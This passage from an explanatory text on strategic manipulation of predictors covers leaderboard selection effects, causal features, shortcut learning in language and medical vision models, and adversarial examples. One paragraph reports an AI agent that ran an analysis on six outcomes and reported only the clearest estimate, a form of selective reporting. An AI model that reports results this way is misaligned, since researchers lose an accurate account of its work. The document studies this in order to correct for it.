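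Real versions differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose ten versions have true scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds noise with the same standard deviation. The top version will score about 22 points above average, half from quality and half from luck. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, which is fair for the half that comes from quality. But a company that can test ten versions still gains about 11 points from luck over a rival that tests one.

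Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the higher score benefits from that noise. One pair of identical copies is too little evidence to estimate how large the advantage is in general.

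The paper also describes advantages that have less to do with choosing scores. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the contest data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure performance on the leaderboard itself. The researchers also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models but had officially listed only 47 as removed.

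Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. Arena's stake has since grown. Its paid evaluation service reached annualized revenue of $100 million, according to Constantin (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

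Some of the rules have changed. In May 2025 LMArena (2025), now Arena, promised that if a provider had tested more than ten versions, it would mark the score as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all votes behind the leaderboard. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), marks the score of any model with private test votes as preliminary until there are "enough" fresh votes. A provider who wants a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. However, the policy now mentions releasing only "a fraction" of the data.

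Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to publish every score, including those from private tests, with no option to withdraw one. They also wanted a limit on private versions, for example three at a time. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of Arena's policy, still lets providers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test ends. But once Arena begins testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

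### Which remedies fit?

Arena's main remedy is for the decision-maker to collect a new sample. Fresh votes arrive after the company has chosen its model, so the company can't have chosen it for good luck in those votes. If the old votes still count, the fresh ones only dilute the boost from earlier luck. A model with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 fresh ones keeps about three fifths of that boost. A college could give every applicant one new test and ignore earlier scores. This works even if the college doesn't know how many tries applicants have had, but in the normal example it loses the extra information contained in the best of a known number of tries.

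Registration requires agents to record each attempt before they know the result. In the earlier example with one or ten tries, learning the number of tries cuts the loss from 0.56 to 0.38. A leaderboard could publish how many versions each company tested without revealing anything else about them, and readers could then allow for luck.

Automatic logs can serve as a register. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that analyzed data on attitudes to immigration and welfare. According to its logs, the agent ran the same analysis on six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate". The reported p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, was 0.0123. The researchers reran the agent's choices on resampled data to see how it selected results, and the corrected p-value was 0.0299. The standard cautious correction,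 which multiplies the reported p-value by the number of attempts, would have given 0.074. A log of the agent's choices therefore allows a smaller correction than the number of attempts alone, and a reader with neither would have accepted 0.0123 as reported.

Mandatory disclosure of every result goes further and cuts the loss in the example to 0.30. It also removes most of the reason to keep retaking the test, since an extra result is as likely to lower the average as to raise it. It works better when results are quick to read, as test scores are, than when each one is a long paper. Both registration and disclosure depend on someone being able to detect unrecorded attempts. A college can ask the testing company for an applicant's full record, but it can't count the practice tests the applicant took at home before deciding to register for the real one.

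## Is it safer to predict from causes than from correlates?

Practice tests at home may also teach an applicant some mathematics, in which case the higher score is partly earned. Most of the models so far assume instead that an agent's label stays fixed when its features change. If the label can change too, another possible defense against manipulation is to rely on *causal features*. These help bring about the label, so an agent who changes one of them also changes the label.

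Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a company that hires programmers partly for their contributions to open-source software. Contributors tend to be more skilled, and either of two causal diagrams could explain why:

contributions → skill

skill → contributions

An arrow means that changing the thing on its left changes the thing on its right, but not the reverse. In the first diagram, people become better programmers by contributing. In the second, good programmers contribute more, but contributing doesn't make them better.

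Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants contribute, and that 40 of these are skilled, compared with 10 of the other 50. A company that hires only contributors is right about 80 of the applicants. The other 50 then hear about the rule and start contributing. If the first diagram is correct, 40 of them will end up skilled. The company hires all 100, of whom 80 are skilled, so it is still right about 80. If the second diagram is correct, the company hires all 100 and only 50 are skilled. The past data look the same under both diagrams.

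Miller and colleagues define improvement as how much agents' responses to a rule change the label on average. It is 0.3 per applicant under the first diagram, since 30 more people become skilled, and zero under the second. Because this is an average, a rule can count as rewarding improvement even if many individuals game it.

### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that reward improvement can also work out which variables cause which. Suppose a method takes past data and a list of manipulation costs, and either returns a rule that leads to improvement or reports that none exists. To find out whether contributions cause skill, one can make skill the label and let applicants change only their contributions. If contributions cause skill, some rule will raise skill, and the method will return one. If skill causes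 contributions, changing contributions can't affect skill, so the method will report that no such rule exists. Repeating this test for every linked pair of variables gives the whole causal diagram.

Past data alone generally can't determine these directions, so the method must get causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment. The proof assumes that whenever one thing causes another, some change in the first raises the second on average. Miller and colleagues stress that their results are "not hardness results per se". Causal questions can often be answered, and the theorem only rules out designing good incentives without answering them. Miller and colleagues also prove a similar result for working out the costs that Milli and colleagues assumed in their study of social burden. Under that assumption, a change costs more the more it raises an agent's qualification.

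Avoiding non-causal features is not always necessary, however. An exam score is an effect of knowledge, not a cause, since adding ten points to a student's mark doesn't increase what the student knows. Yet exams make people study, because for many students studying is the easiest way to raise the score. Miller and colleagues give a numerical example in which the rule uses only an effect of the label, but agents save effort by raising that effect and a cause of the label together. If the interaction term in the cost matrix is −0.5, every agent's label rises by 0.5.

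Whether a change is improvement thus depends on the agent's action as well as the feature. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, model students who can raise an exam score either by studying, which may fail, or by hiring an impostor, whom the college may catch. If the chance that studying works and the chance of catching a cheat total at least 1, a higher threshold always makes unqualified students more likely to cheat. As the threshold approaches a level that almost nobody reaches, neither action helps much, so studying loses its advantage. If the two chances total less than 1, cheating first rises with the threshold and then falls. Unlike in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, a stricter rule therefore doesn't reliably push people toward improvement.

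### Two kinds of shift

Causal features also matter to a decision-maker who wants only accurate predictions. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, separate two kinds of distribution shift that agents' responses can cause. In the hiring example, the share of contributors rises from 50% to 100% under both diagrams. If contributions cause skill, 80% of contributors are skilled both before and after, so only the distribution of the feature shifts. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. If skill causes contributions, the skilled share of contributors falls from 80% to 50%, so the relation between feature and label shifts as well.

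A change in the relation between a feature and the label does more damage than a change in the feature's distribution alone, but a decision-maker who knows how hard it is for agents to change the feature can calculate the new relation from past data. Agents who change a non-causal feature keep their old labels, so the group at the new value is a mixture of the agents who were already there and those who moved. With a causal feature the relation stays the same, but agents may move to values that were rare in the past, where the decision-maker has little evidence about the relation.

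A causal feature keeps its relation to the label only if it is independent of the hidden causes. Suppose that talented people are more likely to contribute and would also become skilled without contributing. Contributing might then raise the newcomers' chance of being skilled from 20% to only 50%, rather than the 80% expected from past data. The company would hire 100 people, of whom 65 would be skilled. Contributing does cause skill here, but a naive rule overestimates its effect.

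Horowitz and Rosenfeld's training method predicts how labels will change. It first learns from past data how the label depends on all the features, using the non-causal ones as evidence of the hidden causes. For each candidate rule, it predicts how agents would change their features, then predicts their new labels from their new causal features and their old non-causal ones. It uses the old non-causal values because changing a non-causal feature doesn't change the hidden cause behind it, so the old value remains better evidence of that cause. Once a rule is in use, the method estimates those old values from the altered data and keeps learning. An optional exploration term rewards rules that move agents toward feature values that are rare in the past data.

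Tests of this used records of card fraud and spam, with simulated agent responses. Each figure is the share of correct predictions after agents respond.

| Training method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Treats every change as gaming | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Predicts changes in labels | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| Predicts changes in labels, with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% |

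The gain on the fraud records came from getting agents to change their features in ways that improved their labels, while the gain on the spam records came from avoiding harm. Horowitz and Rosenfeld had altered one causal feature in the spam records so that increasing it helped up to a point and then hurt. The method that treats every change as gaming pushed agents past that point, and 7.2% of them went from a good label to a bad one.

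No dataset records what label a person would have had with different features, so the researchers computed the new labels from a model they had built. The experiment shows that the method can handle complications like these, but it doesn't show that they are common.

Greater accuracy also didn't make the agents better off. On the fraud records, their labels improved far more often with the most accurate method than with the one that doesn't account for their responses, but their average payoff after costs was lower (−0.65 versus 0.25).

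The method requires someone to label which features are causal. Accuracy fell slowly when the researchers deliberately mislabeled some features, but sharply when they discarded those features instead. A decision-maker who isn't sure whether a feature is causal is therefore probably better off keeping it and guessing its label.

### When part of the cause is hidden

Góis, Günlük and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, make a stronger case for ignoring non-causal features. Their diagram, with their example of a loan, looks like this:

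income → repayment ← socioeconomic status → education

The lender can't observe socioeconomic status, which affects both education and repayment. Education therefore helps predict repayment, but in this diagram getting more education doesn't make a borrower more likely to repay, so education is a spurious feature.

Góis and colleagues prove that a rule using only causal features can make no errors if agents are willing to move far enough. They give an example that fits the loan story. Applicants' incomes are spread evenly on a scale from −1 to 1. Half of the applicants have high status and repay if their income is at least −0.5. The other half repay only if it is at least 0. Education is also spread evenly, but is one unit higher on average for those with high status. A loan is worth 0.5, and changing either feature costs 1 per unit, so nobody moves more than half a unit.

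Suppose the lender requires an income of 0 and ignores education. Everyone between −0.5 and 0 raises their income to 0, where all borrowers repay whatever their status. Raising it that far isn't worthwhile for those below −0.5, so the lender rejects them. They wouldn't have repaid, so the lender decides every case correctly.

The table gives the error rates of this rule and two others. The naive rule uses both features and is the best straight-line rule for past data. The last column assumes that education costs a tenth as much to change.

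| Rule | Past data | After responses | After responses, cheap education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 7.7% | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Income of at least −0.5 | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Income of at least 0 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

When both features are equally hard to change, nobody responds to the naive rule by getting more education, because raising income is more effective. The rule fails because it lets many applicants stop raising their income at a level where they will still default. When education is easy to get, everyone gets enough of it to qualify, but nobody's ability to repay changes, and 37.5% default.

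The second rule uses only a cause of repayment and fits the past data as well as the third does, yet it is wrong a quarter of the time. So using only causal features isn't enough. The lender also has to set the threshold high enough that everyone who just reaches it will repay.

### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that such a threshold exists. The theorem requires that hidden status affect the outcome only within a limited range of incomes and that everyone above that range repay, but real borrowers with high incomes sometimes default. It also requires that causal features and status together fully determine repayment, and that raising a causal feature never make repayment less likely. Agents must know the rule, and every agent in the uncertain range must be willing to move out of it. If half of the applicants in the example would move only a quarter of a unit,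 the lender would wrongly reject about 3% of all applicants.

The theorem doesn't cover cases where agents can't move far enough. In the example, the income-only rule remains the best straight-line rule as long as agents will move at least a third of a unit. At a third of a unit, it wrongly rejects about 4%. Below that, the best rule also uses education.

Góis and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with other distributions. The more effort agents were willing to put into changing their features, the less weight the best rule gave to the spurious feature, until it gave none. Rules that used that feature did badly when agents put in more effort than the designer had expected, but income-only rules designed for large enough changes kept working. The pattern also held when the researchers used incomes and ages from a credit dataset and simulated only the hidden cause and repayment.

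When chance affects repayment at every income, no rule can be perfect, but Góis and colleagues show that a rule based on causes still has a limited loss. They measure loss by *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the rule gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. They split the loss after agents respond into three parts. The first is pure chance. The second, *incomplete information*, comes from not knowing the hidden cause. The third, *transfer error*, comes from applying a relation that was learned from past data and no longer holds.

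An income-only rule has no transfer error in the diagram, because income and status are independent and the relation between income and repayment stays the same. It loses more to incomplete information because it ignores education as a clue to status. That loss can't exceed the uncertainty about status, which is 0.69 if status is equally likely to be high or low. Transfer error has no such limit. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 99%, applicants reach exactly 99% by adding education, and only half of them repay. The average loss for those applicants is 2.31, compared with 0.69 if the lender had given each of them a 50% chance. If the lender requires 99.9%, the loss rises to 3.45.

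This comparison is between rules fitted to past data. A lender who knows the agents' costs could anticipate their responses and still make some use of education, as the strategy-robust rules in earlier examples did with easily gamed cues. Rules based on causes have their greatest advantage when the lender doesn't know how strongly people will respond.

### Do applicants gain or lose?

In the loan example, 75% of applicants get loans under the income-only rule with a threshold of 0, compared with 87% under the naive rule. Applicants also spend slightly more on raising their incomes. Their average payoff is about 0.31 instead of 0.38, so they are worse off in the short run, as models of social burden would predict.

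But under the naive rule, 16% of applicants get a loan and then default. Góis and colleagues calculate that applicants do better on average under the income-only rule if a default harms the borrower by more than about 0.43, on a scale where a loan is worth 0.5. So applicants can gain on average even if they would rather get a loan and default than get no loan, because some who would have defaulted under the naive rule instead raise their incomes further and repay.

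Some people are clearly worse off, which the average doesn't show. About half of the 12% who no longer get a loan would have repaid it. These people have high status and low incomes. Under the naive rule they would have raised their incomes just enough to qualify and repay, but they can't raise them to 0.

### Doing without a list of causes

Most of this work needs someone to sort the features in advance. For example, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) studies agents who can both game and improve, but still separates the features that reflect real improvement from those that only help with gaming. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) object that decision-makers often lack the knowledge to do this. They assume instead that an agent who moves to new feature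 values has the same chance of a good label as people who had those values all along.

In the hiring example, this assumption is true if contributions cause skill but badly wrong if skill causes contributions. The approach avoids the list by treating every feature's association with the outcome as entirely causal. Miller and colleagues call a deterministic version "the strongest possible causal model". Shrivastava and colleagues themselves leave causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.

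If the assumption holds, treating every change as gaming can be too strict. Shrivastava and colleagues compared four methods on US census income records, with simulated responses and labels. The error rates were 40.6% for the ordinary classifier, 36.1% for an earlier method that also allows for improvement, 19.5% for one that treated every change as gaming, and 6.4% for theirs. On another set of income records, their method had an error rate of 15.8%, slightly worse than the 15.5% for the method that treated every change as gaming.

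They also state that, with one feature, the best threshold always lies between the naive one and the one that treats every change as gaming. The upper limit seems to need a further condition. Suppose that there are 100 applicants, one at each exam score from 0 to 99, and that coaching can add ten points. Nobody below 50 is qualified, while 51% of those from 50 to 89 are, and 99% of those with 90 or more. The naive threshold is 50, and the one that treats every change as gaming is 60. A threshold of 60 gives about 20 errors. A threshold of 90 gives between 15 and 16, because everyone from 80 to 89 takes the coaching and nearly all of them are then qualified. When a feature has a large effect at one value, setting the threshold there can reduce errors by leading more people to reach it.

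Shrivastava and colleagues recommend treating every change as gaming when a decision-maker can't estimate how labels will change. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best rule of this kind is at least as accurate as the naive rule. But the theorem covers ideal rules, and rules trained on real data may be less accurate than the naive rule. On law school records, the classifier trained this way was wrong 30% of the time, compared with 5% for the ordinary one.

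### How responses can reveal causes

A decision-maker can also find out which features are causal by watching what happens when people change them. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary university whose records show that applicants' school grades and the make of car their parents drive to the visit day both predict success. If the university gives weight to the car, families rent expensive cars. Their children do no better than before, so the link between cars and success weakens, and the university gives cars less weight when it next refits its model. Applicants respond to a weight on grades by studying more, and they then do better at university, which confirms that weight.

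Bechavod and colleagues prove that regularly refitting a predictor on all the data so far can recover the true effect of every feature. In their model, each agent puts all their effort into the one feature where it raises the prediction most, so different features change at different times. If people always changed two features together, no amount of data would show which one mattered. The model also assumes that the changes are real and that there are no hidden causes. If applicants forged their grades, a university would see higher grades without better results and might conclude that studying is useless.

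Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, allow for a hidden cause, such as a family background that raises both test scores and college grades. They use *instrumental variables*, a standard method from economics. An instrumental variable changes a feature, affects the outcome only through the features, and is unrelated to the hidden causes. A college's admissions rule can be one if the college varies it at random.

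Suppose the college tells some randomly chosen applicants that test scores will count for more. Their scores rise by 20 points on average, but their later college grades are the same as everyone else's, so raising test scores has no effect on college grades. The college tells another random group that school grades will count for more. Their school grades rise by 0.2 and their college grades by 0.1, so each extra point in school grades adds half a point in college. Family background can't explain these differences, because the groups are alike on average. Harris and colleagues' method estimates such effects for all the features at once, by first estimating how the rule changes each feature and then how the outcome varies with those changes.

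They tested it on data based on the records of 1,000 students, changed so that school grades affected college grades and test scores did not. As they explain in an article on AIhub, ordinary regression estimated that 100 extra points on the test raised college grades by about 0.05 points, when the true effect was zero, and adding more applicants did not correct this. The error in their method's estimates halved each time the number of applicants quadrupled.

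This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues' theorem, since varying the rule is an experiment and goes beyond past data. Small random changes to a sensible rule are enough, although smaller changes require more applicants. But the college must judge otherwise identical applicants by different rules, which some of them may find unfair. Harris and colleagues also assume that the college learns how every applicant turns out, while a real college never sees the grades of people it rejected. Effort may also affect the outcome in ways that no feature records. For example, a driver who responds to an insurer's rule may become more careful in general, and the method would then attribute the effect of that care to whichever features the insurer measured.

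### Cost and causality

Whether a feature is causal and whether it is hard to change are separate questions. The table gives an example of each combination for a lender, though the causal claims are only plausible guesses.

| | Costly to change | Cheap to change |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A steady income: few people will change it for one loan, and those who do will be more likely to repay. | Automatic repayments: most people will sign up, and fewer will miss a payment. |
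| Not causal | Ten years at the same address: hardly anyone will stay put to please a lender. | Spending spread over several credit cards: many people will do it, and it won't change their risk. |

A predictor is protected from manipulation if its cue is too difficult or expensive to change, or if the cue causes the label, so that changing the cue also changes the label. Only the cue in the bottom right cell has neither protection.

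Góis and colleagues used simulations to compare the two cells in the bottom row. A rule that used both features did far worse than one that used only the causal feature when the spurious feature was much easier to change, and slightly better when the spurious feature was harder to change. A lender who is unsure how hard a spurious feature is to change therefore risks more by using it than by leaving it out, at least if the rule won't take gaming into account.

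When people can easily change a causal feature, predictions based on it stay accurate, but the feature may stop distinguishing one person from another. Suppose that half of all borrowers use automatic repayments and 90% of them repay, compared with 60% of the rest, and that the automatic repayments cause the whole difference. If everyone signs up, 90% of all borrowers will repay, as the lender predicted. The lender loses less money, but can no longer use automatic repayments to tell who will repay.

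Predicting from a cause protects the lender only if borrowers who respond to the rule actually change that cause. Income helps people repay, but the lender sees only a payslip, which can be forged without any change in income. If a forgery costs $50 and a real raise takes a year of extra work, these borrowers will mostly buy forgeries, and reported income will behave like the cue in the bottom right cell. The lender can prevent this by checking payslips with employers, which makes a successful forgery harder to get than a real raise.

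## How is manipulation related to spurious correlations in machine learning?

An applicant who forges a payslip to get a loan breaks the link between reported income and repayment. Such links also break without deliberate manipulation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of image classifiers that recognize cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach. Most of the cows in their training photographs stood on grass, so grass was good evidence of a cow. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut* because relying on it solves the task on familiar data in a way the designer didn't intend.

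### Why does training pick up shortcuts?

Training usually selects the rule with the lowest average error on past cases, regardless of why its cues work. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. The animal's shape, as the classifier detects it, indicates the right animal in 80% of photographs. The background, grass or sand, does so in 90%, and the two cues' errors are independent. The cues then disagree in 26 of every 100 photographs, and the background is right in 18 of those 26. The rule with the fewest errors therefore always follows the background, and it labels a cow on a beach a camel. More photographs of the same kind won't help, because the background will be right in 90% of those too.

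A cow's shape isn't a causal feature either, because being a cow causes an animal to look like one. In image recognition, as in diagnosing an illness from its symptoms, the most reliable evidence is often an effect of the label. Shortcuts are a problem because their relation to the label is unstable, but non-causal features can have a stable one.

### Shortcuts in current models

Language models also learn shortcuts. The forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model trained to tell computer code from prose on examples where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. When given Spanish prose or English code, the model sorted it by language. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies a less obvious shortcut, in which language models link sentence patterns with topics. Zewe explains in MIT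 News that a model that has learned to answer "Where is Paris located?" might also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but no meaning.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models multiple-choice questions about medical images. The models answered 62.6% correctly with the image and 54.0% without it. Some of the accuracy without the image is legitimate, since the questions often describe the patient, but some comes from how people write exam questions. The right answer is sometimes longer and more specific than the wrong ones. When the researchers edited 306 questions to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong answers 9.5 points more often, so anyone who knew about this shortcut could have used it to steer the models' answers.

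The best commercial models also rely on more than the finding they are asked about. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including versions of GPT-6 and Gemini 4, on images in which experts had outlined a polyp, tumor or other finding. Asked whether the finding was there, the models were right on 83% to 89% of the images that showed one. After software was used to fill in the outlined area and erase the finding, the models still reported it in 41% to 62% of the 219 edited images.

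No model reported a finding when given a plain grey image instead, so the question alone didn't produce these answers. The surrounding tissue or a visible instrument may have prompted them. Incomplete erasure may also have contributed, since specialists still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased images they checked. But the models reported the finding 43% of the time on the 20 images where specialists didn't see it, so visible traces can't be the whole explanation. With only 20 images, the true figure could be from about 32% to 56%.

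Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images. It reported only 9.6% of the erased findings and still got 85% of the images with a visible finding right. But the improvement did not carry over to unedited images. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp, the model did no better than the untrained version.

How much a model needs the image also depends on the questions. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), one set of questions covered only findings that were present, and on that set a text-only model outscored models that used the X-rays. On questions that needed the image, every system that used it did better than the text-only model.

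### Three ways a cue can fail

In these examples the cue fails because the new data differ from the training data, not because anyone gains from the failure. The table compares these accidental failures with gaming and deliberate attacks.

| | Conditions change by accident | An agent moves the cue for gain | An attacker moves the cue to cause errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A hospital buys a new scanner. | A borrower spreads spending over several credit cards. | Someone alters an image so that a classifier misreads it. |
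| Who moves the cue? | Nobody with a stake in the prediction | The agent, if a better prediction is worth the cost | An opponent, in whichever direction causes a mistake |
| Does the movement depend on the rule? | No | Yes. Agents change what the rule rewards. | Yes. The attacker looks for the rule's weak points. |
| Which remedy fits? | Refit the rule to data from the new conditions, or train on varied conditions. | Commit to a rule that allows for agents' responses, and favor cues that are costly to change or causal. | Train on the worst changes an attacker could make, or drop the cues that allow them. |

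If a spurious correlation breaks by accident, such as when a scanner is replaced, retraining works because the new scanner stays the same whatever rule the model learns. If it breaks because people are gaming the model, a new rule changes what they have reason to do, so repeated retraining can fail to settle. Retraining after an attack gives the attacker a new rule to target.

The words in an email can mislead a spam filter in three ways. The words in legitimate email change when people start discussing a new topic. Spammers add words common in legitimate email to get their messages through. A saboteur might put spam words into a company's legitimate email so that the filter blocks it.

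### Many weak cues against one sturdy cue

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a model of attacks simple enough to calculate by hand. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One robust feature matches the label 95% of the time, and *d* weak features each have a variance of 1 and a mean of 3/√*d* times the label.

With 10,000 weak features, each has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, and alone predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, leaving a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. A learner that minimizes average error will rely mostly on the weak features, because the robust feature is right only 95% of the time.

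Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 6/√*d*, or 0.06, against the label. Each weak feature's mean moves from 0.03 in the label's direction to 0.03 against it, so their average gives the right label only about 0.1% of the time. The shift is small compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1. A shift of that size can't turn the sturdy feature from +1 into −1, so that feature still gives the right label 95% of the time. The best combination of all the features is right 99.95% of the time before the attack, slightly more often than the average of the weak ones, but only 0.6% of the time after it.

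Tsipras and colleagues consider only an attacker, but the same numbers can illustrate how accidents and gaming differ from attacks. In each case below, the weak features move by up to 0.06, and the original rule predicts +1 whenever their average is above zero.

| What moves the weak features | Accuracy of the original rule | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| A new camera raises them all by 0.06. | 50% | Refit the rule, which moves the threshold to 0.06 and restores 99.9%. |
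| Agents who want a +1 raise them by up to 0.06. | 50% | Announce a threshold of 0.06 in advance, which also restores 99.9%. |
| An attacker shifts them all by 0.06 against the label. | 0.1% | Use the sturdy feature, which is right 95% of the time. |

The stricter threshold works against gaming for the same reason that requiring 70 books worked in the school example. But it fails against an attacker who lowers the features of the +1 cases. Reversing the rule would correctly classify 99.9% of the attacked data, but the attacker could then defeat the reversed rule by leaving the features unchanged.

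Tsipras and colleagues prove that no combination of the features avoids this trade-off. The sturdy feature is right in 950 of every 1,000 cases. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data makes only ten mistakes, so it must follow the weak features in at least 40 of the 50 cases where the sturdy feature is wrong. An attacker can make the other 950 cases look just like those 50. The classifier will then follow the weak features in at least 80% of the 950 and be right in at most 190, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. For a classifier that is 96% accurate on unaltered data, the limit is 76%.

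The sturdy feature is the better choice only if attacks are common enough. If an attacker alters 2% of cases, the average of the weak features is still right about 98% of the time. The sturdy feature becomes more accurate when attackers alter more than about 5% of cases. The share of altered cases may grow once attackers learn that the attack works.

The usual defense is *adversarial training*. At each step, the training program searches for the most damaging change an attacker could make to each example, then adjusts the classifier to reduce its error on the changed examples. Like a committed rule, the resulting classifier is chosen in anticipation of the response. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, adversarial training produces a classifier that is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

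On real images, adversarial training takes longer and may need more data. It improved accuracy on unaltered handwritten digits when there were few training examples, but reduced it when there were many. A digit classifier also became more robust without adversarial training when it used only the features most strongly related to the label.

Dropping easily gamed cues makes more sense against an attacker than against borrowers. A lender can keep a small weight on such a cue because borrowers then have little reason to change the cue. An attacker who can make changes up to a fixed size will make the largest change allowed, however small the weight is.

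### Fragile features in real images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary image datasets contain many cues like the weak features. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, deliberate change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier go wrong. They suggest that such changes alter real evidence that people don't notice.

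They rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiply it by the label (+1 or −1) and average over all cases. The feature is *useful* if the result is above zero, and *robustly useful* if the result stays above zero after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. In the model with 10,000 weak features, the sturdy feature scores 0.90, and 0.84 after a shift of 0.06. The average of the weak features is more useful, with a score of 0.95, but it is not robustly useful because its score falls to −0.95 after the attack.

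To test whether fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the photograph to that class, and changed its label to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these seemingly mislabeled photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

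Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that the small changes might also have added faint traces of robust features, and estimates that these could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. Another version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. Ilyas and colleagues gave all the photographs of one class the same wrong label, so that any robust features a classifier learned would lead it to the wrong class, yet it was still right 43.7% of the time.

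Some adversarial examples don't exploit predictive features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a classifier from different random starting points. If an altered image misleads one copy but not the others, it probably exploits a quirk of that copy. Crawford and colleagues call such images *adversarial bugs*. When they flipped, cropped or slightly rotated these images, the attacked classifier classified them correctly again 86% of the time. Images from ordinary attacks still misled it 95% of the time.

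Bugs were common when the attacker could make only very small changes, while larger changes mostly exploited fragile features. A defense can remove a bug without losing information, because a bug is not evidence of anything, but it loses information when it drops a fragile feature.

Crawford and colleagues also found that filtering a dataset is a weak defense. Ilyas and colleagues had made a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it gave some resistance to attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a classifier trained on such data was right only 2.0% of the time under a stronger attack, compared with 61.6% for one trained adversarially. The filtered images still contained non-robust features.

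Fragility depends on what an attacker can change, just as whether a cue is worth manipulating depends on what an agent gains. Ilyas and colleagues prove for a simple case that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between how much a change affects the evidence and how large it is by the attacker's measure. A shift of 0.06 is six times the standard deviation of the weak features' average, which is 0.01, but it is small to an attacker who measures changes one feature at a time.

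### Looking for relations that stay the same

When conditions change by accident, a designer may be able to find the unstable cues by comparing several sets of past data. Suppose the photographs of cows and camels came from two countries. The background matched the animal 95% of the time in one country and 85% in the other, an average of 90%, while the shape was right 80% of the time in both. An *invariance method* keeps the shape, because its relation to the label is the same in both countries, and discards the background.

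If the background is right only 30% of the time in a third country, using the shape instead raises accuracy there from 30% to 80%. But if the background is right 88% of the time there, discarding it lowers accuracy by eight points. The comparison also shows that the background is unreliable only if its accuracy differs between the first two countries. If it had been right 90% of the time in both, it would have looked more reliable than the shape.

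Peters and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2016, called *invariant causal prediction*. If a set of features includes all the direct causes of the label, the label should depend on them in the same way wherever the data come from, provided that nothing interferes with the label itself. The method tests sets of features for this invariance and keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes. Testing every set takes too long when there are many features, and raw features such as single pixels are rarely meaningful causes. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead learns new features from the raw data, looking for features that make the same prediction rule the best one in every environment.

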